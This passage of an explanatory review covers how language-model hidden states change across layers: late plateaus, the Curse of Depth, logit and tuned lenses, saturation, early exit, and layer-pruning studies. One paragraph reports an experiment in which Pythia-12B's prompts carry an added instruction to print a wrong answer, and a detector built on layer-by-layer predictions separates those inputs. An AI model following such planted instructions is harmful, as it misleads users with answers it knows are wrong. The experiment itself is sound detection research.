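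They also tested whether the trajectory was stable by moving the state for one prompt to artificial positions and following it through the next layers. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the original path, while those moved at layer 31 often ended far from it. In the conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts describe a return only for the early layers. The test is weak evidence about whether late states are stable, because it used one prompt and the two versions describe the results differently. It does separate stability from size of change, since a layer can barely move the usual state and still fail to bring a displaced one back.

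### Late plateaus and blocks of similar layers

Some models have a distinct plateau shortly before the end, where the hidden state's direction changes little between layers. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, adjacent-layer cosine similarity at the last prompt token exceeded 0.95 in layers 23 to 28 for one combination of model and reasoning dataset. But in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, no layer exceeded 0.94 on some datasets. The plateau therefore depends on the model and, for some models, on the text.

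Linear CKA gives different results because it compares how a set of texts is arranged at each layer. Across thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters, Usama and Jung found a small early block of layers, a large middle block and a late block, with high similarity within each. Of the 417 pairs of neighbouring layers, 403 had a CKA of at least 0.8. The comparison starts from the output of the first layer, so it leaves out the large change from the initial token vectors. CKA also ignores any rotation that all the states share, so it may not show a jump in angle at the last layer.

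In Qwen2.5-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, layers 0–2 and 19–27 grouped together even though the middle layers lie between them. One possible reason is that both ends of the network are closer to the words themselves. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* fits this idea. It compared the states for the same question in English and in another language, and found that they became more alike in the early layers, stayed similar through the middle and diverged near the output. If this explanation is right, the late layers are changing how the states of different texts relate to each other, even though the change at each layer looks small.

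The training objective may also affect where the flat stretch lies. Nearly all the models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to restore a whole corrupted sequence over several rounds. Goel and colleagues compared the autoregressive Qwen2.5 with LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch. In LLaDA, cosine similarity between adjacent layers was above 0.95 throughout layers 1–13 and lowest in layers 24–31. Qwen2.5 had no early flat stretch, with bands of lower similarity from layers 2–6 onward.

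A third model, Dream-7B, started from Qwen2.5's parameters and then went through diffusion training, yet its curve stayed close to Qwen2.5's. This suggests that later training does not easily erase the depth pattern left by pretraining. However, the evidence that the training objective affects this pattern comes only from LLaDA, which also differs from Qwen2.5 in other ways. The plateau corresponded to some redundancy. When Goel and colleagues skipped six layers, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on grade-school arithmetic problems, whereas Qwen2.5 kept only 42% with four skipped.

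### The Curse of Depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute small changes in the late layers to pre-layer normalisation. (This is a different Sun from the one who described massive activations.) They found that the angular distance between neighbouring layers approached zero in the last third of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In DeepSeek-7B it fell below 0.2 after layer 18, though 0.2 on their scale is a turn of 36 degrees, which is not negligible.

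The paper's best evidence for the cause comes from two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalisation was. With normalisation before each sublayer, the angular distance gradually decreased with depth. With normalisation after the addition, the early layers changed the state least.

The explanation is based on the growth of the residual stream, which the researchers measure by its variance, or how widely a state's coordinates spread around their mean. Late updates would have to grow too in order to stay as large relative to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that a layer would need an update of length about √L to overwrite a sum of L independent updates of length 1.

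Weight decay discourages such large updates, but increasing the learned scale in a layer's normalisation can partly offset this. According to *Learning in Compact Spaces*, this increase is the likely source of the large outputs in trained models.

Sun and colleagues add an argument about derivatives. The derivative of a sublayer's output state with respect to its input state is

I + (∂f/∂LN) · (∂LN/∂h)

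where I is the identity matrix, f is the sublayer's function and LN is the normalisation. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the state, so the last factor shrinks as the state grows. A small change in a long state then passes through almost unmodified. Their plots for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 show this derivative getting closer to the identity in deeper layers.

A layer can make a large update even when its derivative is near the identity. For example, if it adds the same long vector to every state, its derivative is exactly the identity.

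The theory also supports exponential growth less firmly than the paper's summary suggests. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper derives that the variance is multiplied by roughly 1 + 1/σ at each layer, where σ is the current standard deviation, and bounds the growth between linear and exponential. But multiplying σ² by 1 + 1/σ adds σ, which raises σ by about one half per layer, so the variance grows roughly with the square of the depth. The paper's proof that very deep layers approach the identity, however, assumes exponential growth.

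Exponential growth in the state's norm would not by itself make late updates unimportant. If every layer adds a perpendicular update one fifth as long as the state, the state grows exponentially, but every layer still turns it by about 11 degrees. The account holds only if late updates become smaller relative to the state, and the falling relative change in trained models is better evidence for this than the growth of the norm.

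The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance at the last layer reached about 175 during standard training but about 25 with scaling. Scaling also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71 in a model with one billion parameters.

Better prediction does not show that the late layers contributed more. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), LayerNorm Scaling brought no discernible improvement on three measures of how much a model uses its depth, and it concentrated computation in earlier layers. The scaling also initially makes late updates smaller relative to the state they join. If it makes update l about 1/√l long and all updates are perpendicular, the 64th update is about 6% as long as that state, compared with 13% without scaling. Training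 can change these proportions.

The remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, also fails in deeper models. In the *LayerRoPE* experiments, models using it got worse beyond 96 layers, while those with standard pre-layer normalisation kept improving up to 256. The diagnosis may still be right, because *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) increased depth at a fixed width and found that the variance at the last layer rose and individual layers became less effective. *DepthBench* (2026) found larger and less smooth changes across depth in two designs with altered residual connections, so the size of the change at each depth also depends on the architecture.

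Liu and colleagues interpret the small steps differently, suggesting that many middle layers make similar corrections with different errors, which partly cancel when the residual stream adds them up. They fitted about 200 published training results and found that the depth-dependent part of the prediction loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. In their account, a layer that makes a small update is used inefficiently but still improves the prediction.

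### Flat curves and finished computation

Small changes can add up over a plateau. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a turn of 18 degrees. If six layers in a row each turn the state by that much, in mutually perpendicular directions, the similarity between the first and last states is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, a total turn of 43 degrees. The directions in real models are not exactly perpendicular, but Liu and colleagues found only weak correlation between neighbouring updates. A test of whether the vector has settled should therefore compare the states at the start and end of the plateau, as well as each layer with the next.

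Whether a late decline is unusual also depends on the measure. Pre-normalised models tend to show a late decline in angle on any text, at least until the final jump. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues plotted the Euclidean length of the update instead. A late decline in that length would contrast with the rise that Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama 3.1.

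## How early the final prediction can be read from a hidden state

The prediction may still be changing across layers where the hidden state changes little. Researchers check this by decoding each intermediate state into a ranking of possible next tokens and comparing it with the full network's ranking. The depth at which the two rankings agree depends on the token, the task and, to a surprising degree, the decoding method.

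### The logit lens

The logit lens runs the model's output layer on every hidden state instead of only the last. It applies the final normalisation to h_l, multiplies the result by the output matrix W_U to get the token scores, or logits, and converts these into probabilities with the softmax function:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(Norm(h_l) W_U)

The lens needs no training and works reasonably well on GPT-2. Every layer adds to the same running sum, so intermediate states often use roughly the same coordinates as the final state.

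The logit lens fails in some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often the one the model had just read.

The logit lens can be wrong in a consistent way because it leaves out the later layers' updates, which may not average to zero. If those layers add much the same vector to every state, omitting it causes much the same error each time. Different layers can also store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose the output matrix takes the score for "tea" from the first coordinate and the score for "coffee" from the second. An early layer stores a strong preference for tea as (0, 5), and a later layer changes this to (5, 0).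 Until that change, the logit lens shows "coffee" even though the state encodes a preference for tea.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for both problems by giving each layer its own matrix A_l and vector b_l:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

They kept the model fixed and trained these corrections to bring each layer's decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the example, A_l would learn to swap the two coordinates, and "tea" would be readable from the early layer on. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens in the models they tested. It also relied on much the same features as the model. When they erased directions from the state at layer 18 of Pythia-410M, those that changed the lens's output more also tended to change the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

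The tuned lens's correction can make an answer readable much earlier. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines a small model that completes a phrase about the best of times with "worst". In what individual components added to the residual stream, the logit lens showed this completion only at layers 9–11, while the tuned lens showed it from layer 3.

But because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it learns to anticipate what later layers will compute. Suppose a model has to name the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. At some layer the state may contain "Tchaikovsky" but not yet "Russian". The lens can learn that "Tchaikovsky" usually leads to "Russian", and show "Russian" before the model has computed it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes this point about lenses fitted by regression in general. The paper under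 review, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens was the best of three lenses at predicting the model's output at every depth, but the worst at revealing intermediate steps.

The logit lens and the tuned lens can disagree about which inputs settle late. For each of many multiple-choice questions, Belrose and colleagues recorded when in training Pythia-12B settled on its answer, and at which layer of the trained model that answer became stable. On a task about duplicate questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Questions the model learned later in training therefore tended to settle in later layers according to the tuned lens, but in earlier layers according to the logit lens.

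### The saturation layer

The saturation layer is the layer from which the top token stays the same. It can be later than the layer where that token first reaches the top, because another token may temporarily displace it. The saturation layer can be identified only after the whole network has run.

The hidden state can keep changing after this point. In the following toy model, each state has two coordinates, x and y. The output layer gives "mat" a score of x, "floor" a score of y and "same" a score of −x, with no final normalisation. The prompt is "The cat sat on the".

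| Layer | State | Turn from previous layer | Top token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0.5) | – | same | 0.57 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 90° | floor | 0.55 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 37° | mat | 0.72 |
| 4 | (3, −1) | 45° | mat | 0.98 |
| 5 | (3, 2) | 52° | mat | 0.73 |

The saturation layer is 3, yet the state turns more at layers 4 and 5 than it did when "mat" became the top token. The probability of "mat" also rises and falls again. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small turn can change the top token. Moving from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) changes it from "floor" to "mat" with a turn of only 0.6 degrees.

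Measures of settling also disagree in real models. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) estimated how much of their depth several models used on multi-step tasks. For one model family writing code, the estimate was 0.74 based on changes in the vector's direction, 0.70 based on the decoded probabilities, and 0.85 based on the overlap between top-ranked tokens.

Many tokens saturate only in the last quarter of the layers. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to six open models and found that the share of such tokens ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. It was over half in every model except Llama. These figures come from only nine prompts. Llama tended to repeat itself, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained just 45 different ones. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may be why Llama's tokens saturated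 earlier.

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* found that the leading tokens in GPT-2 XL usually saturate, or stop changing from layer to layer, in order of rank, starting with the top token. A copy of the network with random weights showed the same tendency more weakly, so a regular pattern of saturation is not in itself evidence of learned computation.

### Early guesses and later corrections

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* examines which tokens rank first before the top prediction settles. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B the openings of Wikipedia passages, cut off at random points, and decoded every layer with the tuned lens. They grouped the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia, where the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

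At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens supplied more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced around 80% of these early guesses. When the first layer's guess was a token outside the thousand most frequent, they almost always replaced it. The researchers conclude that early layers, which have gathered little context, rely on the overall statistics of the language, and that later layers replace these guesses with words that fit the context.

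The logit lens shows the opposite, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. The researchers attribute this to the logit lens's known failure in those layers, and they ran two checks on the tuned lens. The tuned lens's average probability for each token was close to the model's final average. When they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most common early guess.

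These checks don't settle whether the early guesses come from the model or the lens. A lens that ignored the input and always gave the average distribution would pass the first check perfectly. *Verbalizable Representations* found something close to this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in roughly the first third of the network came almost entirely from the constant vector b_l. If the same is true of the four open models, many of the early guesses come from the lens rather than the model. Retraining with less weight on "the" is better evidence against this, but it covers only one token and leaves b_l in place. Decoding the early layers without b_l would test this more directly.

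This problem affects the later part of the trajectory less. The researchers recorded the first layer at which the model's final predicted token reached the top rank. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached it at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Part of this gap would arise anyway, since a lens that nearly always ranks a frequent token first will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is a frequent token. But the order was the same when the researchers used the last time a token reached the top rank, which is closer to saturation.

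The layer at which a token became the top prediction also depended on its position in the answer. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict because the earlier ones narrow the options, as "New York" does for "City". A single-token answer took about 15 layers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a longer answer did not need more layers than a single-token answer.

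On questions with fixed options, such as A to D, the options rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, and the model chose among them later. The researchers confirmed this without a lens by taking the hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserting it at the same layer while the model was answering an A-to-D question. The model still chose a letter when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a later one. In three of the models, this switch occurred close to the layer the tuned lens had indicated, but in Llama 3 8B it did not.

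### Saturation by part of speech in a small study

*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, used the logit lens to look for the same difference between word types. It tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2, on 2,500 sentences, 500 each from news, science, children's stories, social media and code. In the 28-layer Qwen model, conjunctions saturated at layer 21.9 on average, determiners and prepositions at about 25, nouns and verbs at about 27, and proper nouns at 27.9.

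Rathi uses "saturation" differently. He tracked the rank of the word that actually came next in the text, even if the model predicted another, and called the word saturated once its rank had stayed the same for five layers. Words that never met this condition received the number of the last layer, so the average of 27.9 out of 28 for proper nouns suggests that most of them never settled. Keeping the same rank is easier for a word ranked first than for one ranked 3,000th, which moves whenever any of its neighbours does. Verbs were never the top guess at any layer in 81% of cases, compared with 33% for determiners. The gap between word types may therefore largely reflect how often the model was right.

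Rathi also built an uncertainty score from how each word's rank changed across layers. It combines how steadily the rank improved, how early the word entered the top 100 and how many layers it spent in the top 10. On 32,453 tokens, the score distinguished wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's output probability.

This small advantage comes from an unfair comparison. The score requires the rank of the correct next word, which nobody knows while a model is generating text, and Rathi fitted its weights on the same sentences. Even so, where the output probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, it did much better than the score, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.601.

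Words whose rank improved sharply only in the last quarter of the network were wrong 86% of the time, under a scoring rule that accepted some synonyms. Their average output probability was 0.035, compared with 0.166 for words that rose early. Output probability was therefore somewhat informative, although Rathi argues that it cannot detect this kind of failure.

Late settling can occur in successful calculations as well as in failed guesses. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of tokens in a model's written solution whose decoded probabilities first came close to the final ones in about the last 15% of layers. In 30 of the 32 combinations of eight model settings and four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, solutions with a larger share of these tokens tended to be correct more often. Each of the 32 correlations was computed from only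 five groups of solutions, so the individual values are noisy.

### Early exit

Early-exit methods such as DeeBERT (2020) and CALM (2022) use these differences to save computation by stopping work on an input or token once its prediction looks stable. The saturation layer can be identified only after the last layer has run, so these methods need a substitute, such as high confidence in the top token or high similarity between neighbouring hidden states. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* instead trained a classifier to detect from the hidden state that the top token was fixed. Stopping when the classifier detected this gave a better balance of speed and accuracy than either substitute, so a small change between layers was not the best available sign that a prediction had settled.

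Tokens differ in the depth they need, and which kinds need the most depends on the text. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) studied models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Spaces needed the least depth in both experiments. Numerals needed the most in a model trained on simple stories, but less than words in a larger model trained on educational web pages.

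Skipping the remaining layers once a prediction settles can reduce computation only modestly when most predictions settle late. In the models Hu studied, excluding gpt-oss-20B, the layers above the average saturation layer held only 7–24% of the parameters. Rathi's simulation skipped 5% of the computation and kept the same prediction for 96% of tokens. It did not test how skipping layers at one token would affect later tokens, which use that token's hidden states.

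### Answers that a lens cannot read

If the logit lens gives the final top token at layer 20, skipping every later layer at that position would leave the top token unchanged. The top prediction at that position has settled in this sense, though its exact probability may not have. A match from the tuned lens shows only that the state contains enough information for a trained correction to guess the final top token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the model may not use information that a lens can decode.

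A late match is harder to interpret because the answer may have been present earlier in other coordinates, as in the tea example, or at another position. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the review of Anthropic's paper describes a model retrieving "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before the later words determine which fact is needed. Attention then carries the relevant fact to the last token. A lens applied only to the last token would show "basketball" late, although the model had retrieved it earlier. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

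The trajectory of predictions decoded from successive layers can differ between ordinary and unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia-12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. A detector trained only on trajectories from normal questions separated the two groups almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. However, a detector based on distance from normal states at a single middle layer did worse than the trajectory detector on only one task. The experiment did not test whether predictions for the questions with the added instruction settled at a later layer.

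Comparing settling depth between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also mislead because Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses on text like the models' pretraining data. If the hidden states for unfamiliar inputs store the same information in slightly different coordinates, such a lens may decode it only at a later layer or not at all, making the prediction appear slow to settle. Inserting hidden states from one run into another, as in the experiment with sentiment questions, avoids this problem because the model's own later layers decode them.

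## What happens when late layers are removed or skipped

Researchers can test whether a model needs a late layer by removing it and seeing what changes. The size of the layer's update doesn't show whether the output depends on it. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that a state is (100, 0, 0) and the model outputs "yes" if the second coordinate ends up larger than the first, and "no" otherwise. One layer adds (0, 0.1, 0), which turns the state by less than 0.06 degrees. A later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 10,000, bringing it to 1,000, so the output is "yes". Without the first layer's small update, the second coordinate would stay at 0 and the output would be "no". Another layer might add 500 to the third coordinate and turn the state by almost 80 degrees, but if nothing later uses that coordinate, removing the layer doesn't change the output.

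When a layer is removed, the layers after it receive states unlike those they received in training, so part of the damage may come from this mismatch rather than from the loss of what the removed layer computed.

### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They repeated the main tests on the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and on three Qwen 3 models.

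They first measured the relative change at each layer and sublayer. It was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine between the update and the state changed sign at about the same depth as the drop. Updates cancelled part of the state through most of the first half of the network and mostly reinforced it in the second half.

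The researchers then skipped one layer, s, and recorded how much this altered the updates of the layers after it. If u_l is the normal update of layer l and ū_l is its update when layer s is missing, the measure is

‖u_l − ū_l‖ / ‖u_l‖

A value of 0 means layer l added exactly what it would have added anyway, and a value of 1 means its update changed by as much as its own length. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might matter only occasionally. This choice makes an effect easier to find, so the low values they found are more convincing.

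Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates made by later layers a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Both had about the same effect on the model's output probabilities. The late layers therefore seem to work largely independently of one another, each adding its own correction to the prediction.

To separate effects on the current token from effects on later ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer at a chosen position and all earlier positions, then looked only at what changed at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens results were consistent with this. The decoded probabilities began to approach the final ones, and the top five tokens began to match the final top five, at about the depth where the effect on later tokens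 faded. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

The Qwen 3 models followed this pattern less closely. Their late updates stayed larger relative to the state, particularly in the 14-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model relied substantially on all its layers, and its early layers mattered less than its late ones. Before about layer 40, its layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens. The model began to combine those results around that layer. Even in this model, the last layers had little effect on later tokens.

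### Multi-step problems and deeper models

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so if a model solves a problem in steps within one pass, the later steps should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by erasing one token's state after a given layer, replacing it with an average state that carried no specific information. The last layer at which erasure still changes the answer shows how far into the network the answer depends on that token's state.

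On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and those belonging to later steps did not matter for longer. The result for a question that chained two facts was less clear, but the second half again contributed little. These were individual prompts, so the researchers also calculated a depth score over larger sets:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

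The effect of skipping layer l is e_l. In a four-layer network, the score is 2 if the effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1 from first layer to last, and 3 if the order is reversed. The experiment used 20 questions for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining facts together, and 20 for each difficulty level in MATH. The score did not rise with the number of steps or the difficulty level, though later work on difficulty partly disputes this result.

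However, the depth score counts only effects on later tokens. If the model used its late layers more for harder problems, but only at the token where it gives its answer, the score would not reflect this.

In the last test, the researchers checked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with one map for every pair of layers, over 1,300 in all. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. If the deeper model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have had no good match in the shallower model.

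They take this as evidence that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more and smaller steps. The experiment covers only one pair of models. The best match can also be imperfect, and anything new in the deeper model would be in the part the map failed to predict. However, across 132 open base models, greater depth predicted higher benchmark scores even after the researchers accounted for width.

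### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations matters less than having them all. Deleting the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading them over a huge number of tokens. The researchers suggest that the first layer is an extension of the initial token vectors, and that the rest of the network cannot identify the current token without it. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

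From these results and others, they proposed four stages of inference:

| Stage | Proposed function | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | join tokens into words and names | early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | work out meaning in context | middle states best distinguish two senses of a word such as "bank" |
| Prediction ensembling | turn these features into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens multiply from about the midpoint |
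| Residual sharpening | remove unlikely candidates | neurons that suppress tokens become common near the end, and feed-forward outputs grow |

To test the last stage, they also made the network apply a block of five layers twice. They found that repeating a block from the second half made the final predictions more concentrated than repeating an earlier one. This supports the idea that late layers sharpen a prediction that has already formed. If so, some large late updates are part of ordinary processing and do not mean that the input is hard for the model.

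The stages are a hypothesis about average behaviour. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The claim about early stabilisation is about differences between inputs, so an average over a million tokens of general text cannot show whether it is true.

### The pruning studies of 2024

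Two papers from March 2024 made the apparent redundancy of late layers widely known. Both describe ways to shrink models by removing the layers that change the hidden state least.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, measured the angular distance between the last token's state before and after a block of layers. They deleted the block with the smallest distance, which was usually late in the network but did not include the last layer. In most experiments they then "healed" the model with a little further training on web text.

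They tested the pruned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects and has four options per question. Accuracy stayed almost level as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came after they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

Other measures showed no such plateau. The error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed, even after healing. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, began to fall as soon as pruning started. GSM8K accuracy may have fallen because the test requires long written answers, in which errors can accumulate. But MMLU accuracy held up fairly well even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so Gromov and colleagues suggested that the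 deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

They also tried removing the deepest layers, except the last, without using any measurements to choose them. Before healing, this did far more damage than their main method, but after healing the two did about equally well. Much of the initial damage was therefore a mismatch that a little training could repair.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, or 1 − cosine, and did not retrain the models in their main experiments. These are some of the scores for Llama 2 7B before and after it lost nine of its 32 layers:

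| Task | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum, summarising news | 19.4 | 0.7 |

The pruned model could still answer exam questions but could hardly write a summary. Men and colleagues replaced the missing layers with small feed-forward networks and retrained the model, but its XSum score rose only to 4.9. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6, after a similar share of its parameters was removed. In a compressed version of the smaller model, removing nine layers left MMLU accuracy at 43% while perplexity rose from 8 to 41. A multiple-choice score can therefore stay the same while the underlying probabilities get much worse.

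The last layer was an exception to the redundancy. Deleting it raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4, and nearly all of the increase came from its feed-forward sublayer. Deleting the attention sublayer alone raised it only to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest treating the last feed-forward sublayer as part of the output layer, which would also help explain why the state often changes direction sharply at the end of the network.

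### How well a small change predicts a harmless removal

Both pruning methods assume that a layer matters little if it barely changes the direction of the hidden state. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this by removing layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measuring accuracy on ten datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important and would have made the relationship look stronger. Across the other 28 layers, the correlation between 1 − cosine and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo.

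The correlations are negative, as the assumption predicts. Removing layers that turned the state more tended to reduce accuracy more. But the relationship is weak. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit explains about 21% of the variation in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

Cosine also gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is a strict test, because being off by one place counts as an error, and putting 28 layers in random order would give about 96% wrong ranks. A more informative figure is the 53.6% of cases in which the rank was substantially wrong by the researchers' own criterion.

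Layer 16 of OLMo is still the clearest counterexample. It hardly turns the state, but removing it reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, to chance. The paper also proves that no positive cosine score, however small, guarantees that a layer is safe to remove. For any such score and any set of distinct labelled inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers every input correctly, but gets every one wrong when the layer with that score is removed, even though that layer turns the state least. The construction works much like the example at the start of this section.

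Which layers matter also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 from OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by only 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 from Mistral improved accuracy on the same mathematics set by about 25% and reduced it on the programming set by about 6%. The cosine scores looked much the same across all ten datasets, so they could not have revealed these differences. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs might likewise have nearly identical curves of adjacent-layer change and still depend on different layers.

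Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated the comparison between reasoning and recall in Llama 3 8B, but at each step they removed the layer whose removal hurt accuracy least on the task's training examples. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they had removed 22% of the layers, and GSM8K accuracy fell only slightly after they had removed two layers. Part of the immediate damage in the earlier study therefore came from removing the wrong layers. Accuracy on GSM8K still held up under much less pruning than accuracy on the other tasks, which gives some remaining support to the idea that mathematical problems need more of the network.

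How important a layer appears in a removal experiment depends on whether the model is fine-tuned afterwards and which other layers are removed. When the researchers removed a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned the model, choosing the layers at random worked almost as well as choosing them carefully. They also found that removing one layer could make another more or less important, so a layer that is harmless to remove alone may become essential once its neighbour is gone.

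Other interventions can also give different results for the same layer. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared two tests of whether a pair of layers is redundant. The first replaces one layer with a copy of the other, and the second swaps their positions so that both still run. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than removing those chosen by the copy test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did about equally well. Removing the single layer chosen by CKA, a similarity measure, raised perplexity in Qwen3-8B by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by the swap test.

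### Models that gain layers during training

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (ICLR 2026) tested a training procedure that starts with a shallow network and repeatedly inserts four layers in the middle. The new layers begin as copies of existing ones and then train with the rest. If weak late layers were unavoidable in transformers, changing only how a model gains its layers during training should not strengthen them.

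The procedure, MIDAS, comes from *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024). Earlier methods copied the last layers and added the copies at the end, which disrupted the usual roles of layers at different depths. MIDAS copies layers in the middle instead, which also makes the network resemble one that runs the same layers several times. The 2026 study added a variant, LIDAS, which copies the layers around the exact midpoint.

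The researchers trained grown models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and compared them with standard models of the same final design that had all their layers from the start. At the larger size, which has 24 layers, they used the tuned lens to read answers from each layer on a task that requires tracking variables' values. The standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while both grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores, and skipping their late layers did more damage.

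The grown models' middle layers were also organised differently. Swapping neighbouring blocks of four layers reduced accuracy only slightly. When middle blocks of eight were swapped, the standard model's accuracy fell to chance, but the grown models' did not. But reversing the order of four consecutive layers often harmed a grown model badly. Each four-layer block therefore seems to work as a unit whose internal order matters.

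The grown models predicted ordinary text about as well as the standard one and did better on reasoning tasks. These are the percentages correct for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, before and after extra training on mathematical text:

| Model | Word problems, before | Word problems, after | Synthetic reasoning, before | Synthetic reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.8 | 23.3 | 34.8 | 42.8 |
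| LayerNorm Scaling | 11.0 | 17.8 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| MIDAS | 16.1 | 24.0 | 40.9 | 55.5 |
| LIDAS | 18.6 | 24.6 | 47.3 | 53.0 |

It is less clear that the grown models reason better *because* they use their late layers more. The model with LayerNorm Scaling, the proposed remedy for the Curse of Depth, used its late layers even less than the standard model did, but scored almost ten points higher on the synthetic tasks before the extra training. The grown models' advantage on word problems also shrank to about one point after that training. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second random seed only at the smaller size.

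### A fact about transformers or about their training

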